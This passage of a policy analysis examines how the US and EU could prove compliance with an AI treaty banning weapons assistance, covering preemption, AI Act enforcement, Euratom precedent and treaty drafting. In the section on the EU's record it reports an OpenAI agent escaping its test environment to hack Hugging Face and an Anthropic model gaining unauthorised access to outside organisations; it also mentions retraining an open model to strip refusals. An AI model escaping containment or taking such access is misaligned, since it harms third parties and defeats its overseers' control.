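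Trahan changed direction in a revised outline of 19 November, which calls for "floor preemption": the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports nationally, and Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

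Congress has not passed any of these proposals, and H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Democrats then take control of the House, so a federal floor looks more likely than it did in the summer. President Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto, and he called for nearly the opposite in his order.

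### What each outcome would leave to report

| Outcome | Nearest example | What the United States could cite |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption without replacement | The ten-year moratorium of 2025 | Federal criminal law, export controls and voluntary testing |
| Replacement by a federal regime | The June 2026 draft | National duties on developers, once they apply |
| Federal floor | The two outlines of 19 November 2026 | National duties, with stricter state laws on top |
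| Prolonged litigation | The Colorado suit | State laws that a court might suspend or strike down |

Preemption without replacement would be the worst of these for the United States. If a treaty required rules for developers, Congress would have removed the only ones that existed, and a reviewer could not attribute the gap to slow legislatures or constitutional obstacles. Some companies would keep publishing safety frameworks, as several did before any state required it, but no official could enforce them. The remaining federal evidence would also be hard to inspect. An ethics watchdog has sued the Trump administration for information about what the watchdog calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

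A federal regime could prove much more than the state laws do. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue orders restricting a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state act contains such a power. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability for wilful violations. Congress would receive every order and reports twice a year, so the State Department would have a record to draw on. The power to issue orders would still not be a standing prohibition on helping people build weapons, because it depends on the Secretary noticing the danger and acting.

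Under a federal regime, one department would also hold most of the evidence. Bullock doubts that the Commerce Department would prioritise the work under its present secretary, who has generally been sceptical about AI safety. If the statute gave it enough discretion, a future Commerce Department might also weaken the AI rules by regulation, as the Treasury did with company ownership reports.

With a federal floor, the United States could show its treaty partners one set of duties that applied everywhere and cite stricter state laws as additional protection. But it could be hard to decide which state laws are stricter. Suppose Congress kept the June draft's 15-day deadline for incident reports and also required audits. New York's act has a 72-hour deadline but doesn't require audits. If courts compared the laws as a whole, they might find New York's weaker and hold it preempted. If they compared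 the laws duty by duty, New York's deadline would survive and the federal audit requirement would also apply. Congress could settle this by specifying the method of comparison in the statute. Otherwise, a treaty report might have to omit the state deadlines until a court decided.

Litigation would leave the laws in place but make them less useful as evidence, especially if the Justice Department was challenging a law that the State Department had cited abroad. A ruling could also leave a law enforceable against some companies but not others. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, federal judges have generally had to limit an injunction to what the plaintiff needs. If xAI won a case against SB 53, California might still be able to enforce the act against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

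### The gap before federal rules are ready

Even a good federal replacement could leave the United States with no working rules for a while. A bar on state law can take effect as soon as the President signs it, but federal rules take longer because an agency has to hire staff, propose rules, read comments and publish final versions. Under the June draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would first have had to write rules on auditors' licences, conflicts of interest and the minimum content of an audit.

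Companies began to report their owners under the Corporate Transparency Act three years after Congress enacted it. If an AI act became law in July 2027 and followed the same pace, its first reports would arrive in July 2030. According to Roll Call, the June draft would have ended the centre's authority three years after enactment, which would also be July 2030. The comparison is a bit harsh, since the transparency rules that the draft borrowed from California might have started sooner, although the audits could not have.

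The treaty would still bind the United States during the gap. Federal officials could give the treaty body a plan with deadlines for the missing rules, as they did when they fell behind in destroying chemical weapons, but this time inspectors would have no stockpile to check in the meantime.

Congress can avoid the gap by letting each state duty continue until its federal counterpart is in force. California's rule on designating a federal standard for incident reports already follows this order. Congress also needs to plan for the end of a temporary bar. A preempted state law usually becomes enforceable again when the federal bar expires, unless the state has repealed it. After three years, though, New York might no longer have an office with the staff to receive reports. If the federal agency's powers expired on the same day as the bar, the United States could have enforceable state laws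 but no office ready to enforce them.

### One national law or several state laws

The case for uniform national law is partly about accountability. A treaty body could question the department that wrote and enforced the rules instead of piecing together answers from three state capitals. The same department could negotiate with other governments and carry out what it agreed. The June draft, for example, would have told two federal agencies to lead efforts to form alliances with allied governments on AI research and technical standards, which state offices are badly placed to do. Companies would have one set of duties. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute commentary on Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI framework, argues that a federal law must be "unifying" and "preemptive" because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

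The White House's foreign policy argument partly supports this case, because a country that makes promises to other countries about AI needs a national government that can keep them. That is a reason for Congress to write federal rules, but it does not justify removing state rules with nothing to replace them.

Supporters of state authority point out that California's rules are in force and the federal ones are not. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling" and stop states from responding to new harms. Bullock thinks the June draft contained the best federal rules so far, but fears that broad preemption could lock in a framework that was reasonable for 2026 but too weak for later models, because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws.

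The burden of having several laws is fairly small at present, because the three frontier acts share most of their definitions and only a handful of companies have to meet their main duties. The burden would grow if twenty states each wrote a different test for biological risk. Congress could limit it by setting a national testing method and letting states add to it, which would keep most of the benefit of a single standard.

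State laws also give a country backup evidence when it must prove its compliance repeatedly. If a future administration stopped enforcing a federal AI law, New York's attorney general could still sue under a state act that Congress had left in force, and the State Department could at least report that enforcement.

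## How the EU divides enforcement between the AI Office and member states

The European Union has binding rules for developers of the most capable AI models and one central office to enforce them, so it starts with stronger evidence of compliance than the United States. But the rules do not forbid help with weapons, and much of what a ban on such help would require, including criminal law, is up to the 27 member states. A treaty partner would have to work out which obligations are the responsibility of the EU and which are the responsibility of member states.

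### Both the Union and its members can join a treaty

A federation normally joins a treaty as one country, but the EU and its member states can each join treaties in their own names, as the EU did with the Council of Europe's AI convention. Who joins depends on who has the power to carry out the treaty. The Union alone handles trade policy, for instance, while the EU's founding treaties describe national security as the "sole responsibility" of each member state. When a treaty covers both kinds of power, the Union and its members usually all join, in what lawyers call a mixed agreement.

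Member states can also lose the power to make treaties on a subject. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1971 that once the Union has common rules, its members may no longer make agreements that would affect those rules. The AI Act contains common rules for companies that sell AI models in the EU, so the Union would probably have to join any treaty that put duties on those companies. The member states would also have to join, to cover criminal law and national security. A weapons-assistance ban could therefore have 28 European parties, the EU and its 27 members, each responsible for only part of it.

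The EU can require a member state to pass a law or set up an authority, a power Congress lacks over American states. If the member state does not comply, the Commission, the EU's executive, can take it to the Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. The EU can therefore correct a gap in one country's law, though this often takes years.

### Who enforces which part of the AI Act

In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) calls the Act's enforcement model a hybrid. The Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build products on. National authorities supervise most AI systems, which are products such as a program that sorts job applications.

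Article 88, reproduced in full in RGPD's *Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. Under Articles 89 to 93, it can monitor providers, receive warnings from a panel of scientists, demand documents, test a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Article 94 protects providers' procedural rights. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

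These powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce took effect. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

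For AI systems, Article 70 requires each member state to designate at least one market surveillance authority, a body that checks products already on sale. Article 74 gives these authorities their powers. Article 99 governs penalties, including fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover for prohibited practices.

In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI moved part of this work to the AI Office by amending Article 75 of the AI Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026, in force since 27 July). The AI Office already had the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its authority over most of these systems is now exclusive, and it extends to systems built on a model from another company in the same group. The office now also supervises AI systems built into very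 large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems whose provider also developed the model, including those for critical infrastructure such as power grids.

| Subject | Main articles | Who enforces | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 53, 55, 88–94, 101 | AI Office | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Systems built by the model's own developer | 75 | AI Office, with exceptions | New division in force since 27 July 2026 |
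| Other AI systems | 70, 74, 99 | National authorities | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Prohibited practices | 5, 99 | National authorities, or the AI Office where Article 75 applies | Eight bans in force since February 2025, a ninth since 2 December 2026 |
| Military, defence and national security uses | 2 | Nobody under the Act | Outside the Act |

The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over AI systems than over models. The new Article 75a lets its officials enter a company's premises in the EU when they investigate a system. They can copy records and seal rooms, with help from national police if the company resists. The articles on models give the AI Office no such power, so it has to rely on documents, interviews and its own tests of the model.

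### What the Act would prove about a weapons-assistance ban

The Act is strongest as evidence that somebody supervises developers. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, one-tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities and lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among these risks.

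A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter must examine weapons and cyber risks, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and hold back a model that exceeds it. They also send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. As in California, the company largely sets its own limits, but in the EU a public authority receives the documents and can order a change.

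But the Act doesn't prohibit AI models from helping people make weapons. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet, and none of them concerns weapons or cyberattacks. A provider that assessed the risks carefully and took reasonable precautions could comply with Article 55 even if its model sometimes helped somebody make a toxin. If the treaty required each party to ban such help, the Union would not have met that requirement.

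Lawmakers could write a weapons-assistance ban in almost the same words as the EU's newest prohibition, in the Digital Omnibus. The Omnibus bans AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the preamble, the ban also covers systems where such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to adoption, so the EU could pass a weapons-assistance ban fairly quickly if its member states agreed. The Omnibus ban applies to systems, however, so a downloadable model that nobody has yet built into a product might escape it.

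For now, the prohibition has to come from criminal law. EU directives require member states to criminalise hacking and several terrorist acts that involve weapons. Each state defines these offences in its own law, and its own police and prosecutors enforce them. The EU has a public prosecutor's office, but it deals with fraud against the EU budget.

Article 2 excludes AI systems that are solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The preamble, which DATUREX reproduces, extends the exclusion to civilian systems when they are used for these purposes. If a French military laboratory used a commercial chatbot in its research, only France could supply evidence about that use. The American state laws similarly exclude lawful federal activity, but the federal government can supply the missing evidence by itself, while all 27 governments in the EU would have to supply it.

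### One model and one application

Suppose an American developer offers a frontier model in the EU, and an unrelated company in Milan builds a laboratory assistant on it. The assistant then gives a user in Warsaw instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium.

The AI Office would investigate the American developer. It could demand the developer's risk assessment, test whether the model gives the same help again, and require better safeguards. If the failure caused serious harm, the developer would have to report it to the AI Office under Article 55.

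The company in Milan would answer to the Italian authorities, who might have little to enforce. A laboratory assistant probably doesn't fall under the prohibited practices or high-risk categories, and the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 in any case. The Italian authorities could ask the Commission to use its powers over the model, but only where necessary and proportionate for their own tasks under the Act.

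Polish police would investigate the user. Authorities in Brussels, Rome and Warsaw would therefore each have a file on the incident, and the AI Act does not require anyone to combine the files for a treaty body.

If the American developer had built the laboratory assistant itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the application. An Italian or Polish authority that suspected a violation could send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office would have four months to say whether it would act. This arrangement is more common, because most people use a frontier model through its developer's own products. It is also easier for a foreign reviewer to follow.

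The most worrying case is if the Milan company downloads an open model and retrains it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. So the Milan company would probably have none of a model provider's duties, and the AI Office could act only against the original developer, who might have done nothing wrong. A weapons-assistance ban would need to cover the Milan company, and the EU would have to rely on Italian criminal law to show that the company was covered.

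### The record so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers, with one track on safety and another on copyright and transparency. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

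The first hard case concerns cyberattacks. In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The EU is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Some of the questions concern whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

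Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, and that an agent inside another company's servers is operating in those conditions. It could add that providers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's development. Neither argument is certain to succeed. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not be evidence of treaty compliance for attacks during testing. National hacking laws might not cover such attacks either, since they generally require intent, and possibly nobody intended the attack.

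A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It doesn't seem to have done so yet, or to have fined a model provider. The lack of fines is weak evidence of poor enforcement, because four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind. Staffing is a better reason to doubt enforcement. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. The Digital Omnibus now requires the Union to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the ordinary budget procedure.

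The member states have been slower. They had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, but by March 2026 the Commission's public list named a single point of contact for only eight of the 27, according to Marcelin. The list, in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marked three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as still awaiting final national adoption. The Commission may still have been checking notifications from some of the other countries. The list named no contact for Germany, Austria or Belgium, the EU's three federations. In those countries a reviewer may have to deal with three levels of government, as already happens with Belgium's arms licences.

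The listed bodies vary a good deal and include Italy's cybersecurity agency, a Latvian consumer protection centre and Lithuania's communications regulator. They may be well suited to checking ordinary products, but it isn't obvious that they could judge whether an AI laboratory assistant gives dangerous advice about pathogens.

The Commission has warned that it may open infringement proceedings, which can end in the Court of Justice, against states that fail to designate an authority. It does not appear to have taken any of them to court over this so far. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and its preamble gives member states' lateness in creating national authorities as one of the reasons. The postponement may have been sensible for companies, which had no national authority to deal with, but a treaty partner could fairly wonder whether the EU would also postpone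 a treaty deadline after its members missed it.

These delays matter less for weapons than for most of the Act, because the duties on model developers don't depend on national authorities. They would matter much more if the EU added a weapons prohibition to Article 5, since national authorities would enforce it against every company that built on another company's model.

### Saying who is responsible

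Other countries have long wanted to know who is responsible for a breach when the EU and its member states are both parties to a treaty. One common solution is a declaration of competence, in which the EU lists the subjects over which its member states have transferred authority to it.

Annex IX of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has the most developed rules on how an international organisation and its member states divide their powers under a treaty. An organisation like the EU must declare its powers when it joins and promptly report any changes. Member states are presumed to keep any power that hasn't been declared as transferred. Any party can ask who is responsible for a specific matter. If the organisation and its members don't answer within a reasonable time, or give contradictory answers, Article 6 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the injured country can pursue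 any of them for the whole breach.

This rule is clever because only the EU and its members know how they divide their powers, and under Article 6 they bear more of the consequences of any confusion than their partners do.

When the EU joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1998, it declared that it had exclusive power over the conservation of fish stocks but that member states enforced its rules. In 2015, in an advisory opinion requested by seven West African countries, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that where an organisation has exclusive power over fisheries and makes the access agreement itself, the organisation is liable for breaches and its member states are not. On that reasoning, the EU would probably be liable for failures to supervise AI models, where it has exclusive powers and also enforces the rules itself.

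Declarations work less well when the division of powers is in dispute. Ireland sued the United Kingdom under the sea convention in 2001 over a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield. The arbitrators suspended the case in 2003 because they could not tell how much of the dispute involved powers that the two countries had transferred to the Union. Only the Court of Justice could settle that. In 2006 it ruled that Ireland had broken EU law by taking the case to outside arbitrators. A treaty body with a question about who holds powers over AI could likewise find that only the Court of Justice can give a final answer.

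Declarations also go out of date. One written for an AI treaty in June 2026 would have described AI systems built into very large online platforms as mainly the responsibility of national authorities, and the Digital Omnibus would have made that wrong within weeks. A declaration that set out the division of powers for each article of the AI Act, and had to be updated after each amendment, would be far more useful than a general statement that powers evolve.

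### When national authorities apply one law differently

Marcelin notes that researchers worry decentralised enforcement of the AI Act could be uneven. The United States once brought a trade case against the EU over much the same concern.

The EU has a single customs law, but national customs officers apply it. In *EC – Selected Customs Matters* (2006), the United States complained at the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the then 25 member states applied it differently and that no EU institution reliably corrected them. WTO rules require each member to administer its customs laws in a "uniform, impartial and reasonable manner". In one disputed example, some customs offices treated certain flat-screen monitors as computer monitors, which entered duty-free, while others treated them as video monitors, which faced a 14 percent duty.

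The Appellate Body, which heard WTO appeals, accepted that a country could challenge the whole system of customs administration as well as individual decisions. But it lacked the findings it needed to decide whether the whole system was unlawful. It also held that differences in administrative procedure are not a breach in themselves. The United States succeeded only on narrow points such as the monitors. The Union defended the case alone, although national officials had made the decisions.

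A treaty partner worried about uneven AI enforcement would therefore benefit from collecting examples, such as an application that one national authority orders off the market and another ignores. It would also need to show that the difference violates a treaty duty. Trade law expressly requires uniformity, because a trader loses money when two ports charge different rates. A ban on weapons assistance might not, and perhaps doesn't need to. It matters little that some countries are stricter if all of them enforce the ban adequately. A country's complete failure to enforce it would be a breach regardless of what the other 26 member states do.

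### Euratom, and why the IAEA still checks

The closest precedent in weapons control is the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, which the EU's six founding members created in 1957. Commission inspectors check that companies don't divert civilian nuclear material from its declared use. They deal directly with companies, as the AI Office does, and the Commission can punish violations. In 1990, the Commission temporarily placed a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration.

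The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then required countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), meaning inspections and accounting to verify that they weren't making weapons. Euratom's members already had inspectors and didn't want a second set. The Soviet Union, among others, objected that Euratom's members would in effect be inspecting themselves.

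The two sides compromised in an agreement of 5 April 1973, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/193 and which took effect in 1977. The parties are Euratom, its members without nuclear weapons and the IAEA, so the agreement binds both Euratom and the individual countries. Euratom keeps the accounts, sends them to the IAEA and carries out its own inspections. The IAEA must take due account of how effective Euratom's system is, and can limit its own effort to reflect this. But it still verifies Euratom's findings, and this verification includes "independent measurements and observations".

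A protocol sets out how the IAEA and Euratom share the work. IAEA inspectors attend some Euratom inspections and can get part of the information they need by observing Euratom's staff. Under a 1992 partnership arrangement, the two also share equipment and avoid duplicating work. A later protocol, in force since 2004, specifies which declarations each country must make, which Euratom must make, and which they must make together. An AI treaty could copy this division almost directly, with the AI Office reporting on models and each government reporting on criminal cases and its own military uses.

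The IAEA had good reasons to keep checking for itself. Euratom's inspectors work for an organisation run by the governments whose compliance is in question. Euratom also mainly checks the material that companies declare, and its founding treaty exempts material for defence, while the IAEA has to consider whether a government is hiding something. Countries outside Europe also wanted equal treatment. Japan insisted on terms as favourable as Euratom's before it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and any regional exemption would have encouraged other regions to seek their own.

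A treaty body for AI could treat the AI Office the same way, by accepting the Office's routine reports, sending its own experts to some of the tests, and repeating a few of them. This would be harder than measuring uranium, because two teams can question the same model and get different answers, and a provider can update the model between visits. The AI Office would also have to be able to share what it learns, but the AI Act protects companies' trade secrets and other confidential information. Euratom's members solved that problem by agreeing in the treaty to let the IAEA see the accounts.

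## What a convincing national report would contain

A list of statutes is the easiest thing to put in a national report, but a reviewer who remembers the American company-ownership rule will want to know more. That rule kept its good rating for nineteen months after the Treasury had removed its substance. The reviewer will want more detail especially about state and provincial laws, which the government submitting the report did not write and may not control.

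### Six tests for a state or provincial law

| Test | Question | What to attach |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Does the law require what the treaty requires? | The treaty duty and the section of the law, side by side |
| Coverage | Does it apply to every relevant developer and place? | A list of developers, with the law that applies to each |
| Binding force | Must developers obey it? | The penalty clause and the name of the office that can use it |
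| Enforcement | Do officials use it? | Numbers of inspections, inquiries, orders and penalties |
| Records | Can the national government get the evidence? | The statute or agreement that gives it access |
| Durability | Will the law last until the next report? | Pending lawsuits and bills, and any expiry date |

A government should not simply add up a law's scores on the six tests. If a law doesn't match a treaty duty, it proves nothing about that duty, however strictly officials enforce it. A voluntary code has no binding force even if every company has signed it. Weakness on the other tests reduces what a law proves, but the law usually still proves something.

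Enforcement is hard to judge from penalties alone, so it helps to report the number of inspections and inquiries, which at least shows that officials checked for compliance. The national government also needs a right of access to state records. If a state can choose whether to send its incident reports to Washington, federal officials cannot assure a treaty body that their count of incidents is complete.

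National laws can fail these tests too. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about how AI treaties might fail, describes selective and uneven "campaign-style enforcement" in China. It says regulators there may lack the independence or power to uphold national law consistently. China is not a federation, so its national laws would have good coverage but could still be poorly enforced. Compared with national laws, state laws are at a disadvantage mainly on coverage and records.

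### A US report on four treaty duties

Suppose a treaty takes effect in 2027 and gives each party four duties. Each party must forbid the release of models without adequate safeguards against weapons assistance, require developers to test whether their models can provide such assistance, require them to report serious incidents, and penalise violations. The first American report is due in July 2028, when the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois acts should all apply.

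| Treaty duty | State laws alone | Federal floor with state laws above it | Preemption before federal rules exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid unsafe releases | Not met: large developers must follow safety frameworks they wrote themselves | Met only if Congress writes the prohibition | Not met |
| Test for weapons assistance | Partly met: large developers assess catastrophic risk by methods they choose | Met if federal rules require weapons tests | Not met: testing is voluntary |
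| Report serious incidents | Partly met: reports go to state offices, mostly after harm | Met if reports go to a federal agency and include near misses | Not met |
| Penalise violations | Partly met: civil penalties for large developers only | Met for the duties in the federal act | Not met for developers, though criminal law still applies to people who make weapons |

If the State Department had only state laws to cite, it might use an example of federal action to fill the gap on releases. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days. This emergency intervention shows that the federal government can stop a model, but it doesn't establish a standing rule for every developer.

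The entry on testing would also draw questions. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the September call for mandatory testing, and the governments behind that call would want to know what American developers test for. The state acts leave the methods to the companies, so each developer could run different tests and a reviewer could not compare the results.

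The federal government could improve the entry on incidents without new legislation. The states' published summaries are not required to count weapons cases, but federal officials could sign an agreement in advance with the three state offices on which underlying reports the offices will share and when. A treaty body could then read the agreement, though a state could presumably withdraw from it.

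A federal minimum standard would greatly improve coverage and records, but it might not match the treaty's requirements. Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating a draft federal bill. Under the draft, a judge in Washington could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The treaty's rule on releases would apply much earlier, when a developer had inadequate safeguards and nobody yet knew who might exploit the gaps. If Congress enacted that limit without a broader prohibition, the United States would have a national law but would still not meet the treaty's duty on releases.

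If Congress preempted the state laws before federal rules existed, the report would mostly be a timetable showing when each state duty stopped applying and when its federal replacement will start. It should also list anything developers have agreed to do in the meantime.

### How one company can change the coverage

Coverage can change between reports even if the law doesn't. Suppose ten developers together release 40 frontier models a year. Eight of them work in California. The other two are in Texas and Washington State but sell to customers in New York, so state law applies to all ten. One of the California companies, which releases 12 of the 40 models, then moves its staff and computers to Nevada and stops serving customers in California, New York and Illinois.

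| Measure | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| States with a frontier AI law | 3 ÷ 50 = 6% | 3 ÷ 50 = 6% |
| Developers under a state law | 10 ÷ 10 = 100% | (10 − 1) ÷ 10 = 90% |
| Models under a state law | 40 ÷ 40 = 100% | (40 − 12) ÷ 40 = 70% |
| Developers under a federal floor | 10 ÷ 10 = 100% | 10 ÷ 10 = 100% |

A reviewer would miss the change by counting states and would probably underestimate it by counting developers. Even the share of models could mislead if the company that moved had the most capable ones. The company might get the same result without moving its headquarters if a Nevada subsidiary trained its models and released them only in other states.

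Few companies would give up customers in three large states to avoid a safety framework. A developer is more likely to fall outside the state laws by training a model only for its own use, since it would then have no customers to lose.

Whether 90 percent is enough depends on the treaty. If the treaty requires every party to prohibit unsafe releases everywhere, one developer not covered by the law puts the United States in breach. If it requires reasonable efforts, a reviewer would ask when federal officials learned of the move and what they did next. In both cases the report should name the developer and give the date, because a reviewer given only a percentage would not know where to look.

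### What published AI treaty drafts leave open

A treaty could settle many of these questions in its text, but the most detailed draft available does not. That draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans. The draft restricts training runs, computer chips and research rather than weapons assistance, but it would raise the same problem for a federation.

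Each party would have to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction, and could not let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed the training limits. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the main prohibition in similar terms. For the limits on research, each party would create or empower a domestic agency that can impose penalties, and would enact or amend statutes "as necessary". A companion version, *Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has the same duties in the more usual treaty form, with "shall" before each verb.

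The words "as necessary" would let a federation argue that its states' laws were already sufficient. The requirement for an agency weakens that argument, since three state attorneys general are not one agency, but the requirement covers only research. The draft does not specify what kind of law a party needs for the training limits. Scher and colleagues give only federal American precedents for regulating private industry under a treaty: the 1998 chemical weapons statute, the Commerce Department's rules under it, and changes to the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

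The draft has no federal clause, no article on reservations and no other provision on federations. The United States could therefore try to add a federalism reservation, as it did with the conventions on organised crime and corruption.

Scher and colleagues consider a company in one jurisdiction that hires somebody in a second to remotely operate chips in a third. The draft makes each country responsible for the part of the work under its control. If the three jurisdictions are states in one federation, the national government is responsible for all three parts, but each state's law might apply to only one of them, and perhaps to too little of the conduct to punish anyone.

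The draft also doesn't require parties to tell each other when a law changes, although it sets strict deadlines for other information. Parties would have to update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days, announce transfers of AI chips 14 days ahead, and give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. Under either proposal, other countries would have months to prepare if the United States left the agreement, but they might have no warning if an American court suspended the laws implementing it.

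Research on verification mostly deals with machines and people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, including security features in chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. None of the six is a review of domestic law. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) comes closer by suggesting that governments could use similar methods to regulate companies at home. If they did, a state regulator could produce evidence in a form that a treaty body already accepted.

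The Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding AI treaty, has a federal clause and, as LexBlog summarises it, obliges parties to adopt or maintain "legislative, administrative, or other measures". But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that it creates no obligation directed at general-purpose AI, so it contains little about frontier models. MIRI's draft has strict rules for those models but no provision for federations.

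Another possibility is a framework convention. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects for one. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a version in which countries would first agree on shared objectives and then negotiate protocols on urgent subjects, including public safety and security. A weapons-assistance ban and any rule on state laws would both belong in the public safety and security protocol. If drafters put the rule on state laws in the parent convention instead, they would be choosing a federal clause before they knew which duties it would weaken.

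### Drafting choices and their costs

| Choice | Cost to membership | Cost to verification |
|---|---|---|
| No federal clause | Moderate: Canada may need its provinces' agreement first, and the US Senate may want a reservation | Low: a missing rule is a breach at any level of government |
| A clause limited to matters beyond national power | Low for Canada, but the clause offers the United States little | High: reviewers have to interpret foreign constitutions |
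| A duty to legislate nationally if a state's law lapses | High: governments must promise laws their parliaments have not passed | Moderate: reviewers must establish when the law lapsed and whether the replacement is equivalent |
| A single national authority | Low: many countries already have one for chemical weapons | Low, if the authority can get state records |
| Notice of repeal or injunction within a fixed time | Very low | Low, but reviewers still learn little about laws that officials ignore |

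Any AI treaty could easily include a national authority and a duty to give notice. The authority would need access to state files. Congress cannot make state officials run a federal programme, but it could require developers to send the authority a copy of everything they file with a state.

The United States might give the role to a private regulator. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, the industry and the administration could soon agree on a frontier AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Such a regulator might have technical expertise that state offices lack. The treaty should still require a government department to answer for the regulator's reports, because other countries cannot easily hold a private association to a treaty.

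The notice rule should cover agreements not to enforce a law, as well as repeals and injunctions. Colorado's AI law was still on the books when the state agreed not to enforce it during xAI's lawsuit, and a rule limited to court orders might miss such an agreement. The UN convention on organised crime already requires parties to submit their money-laundering laws and any later changes, but it sets no deadline. Thirty days would be a reasonable limit for this rule, and a federal government could hardly claim not to know about an injunction that its own Justice Department had requested.

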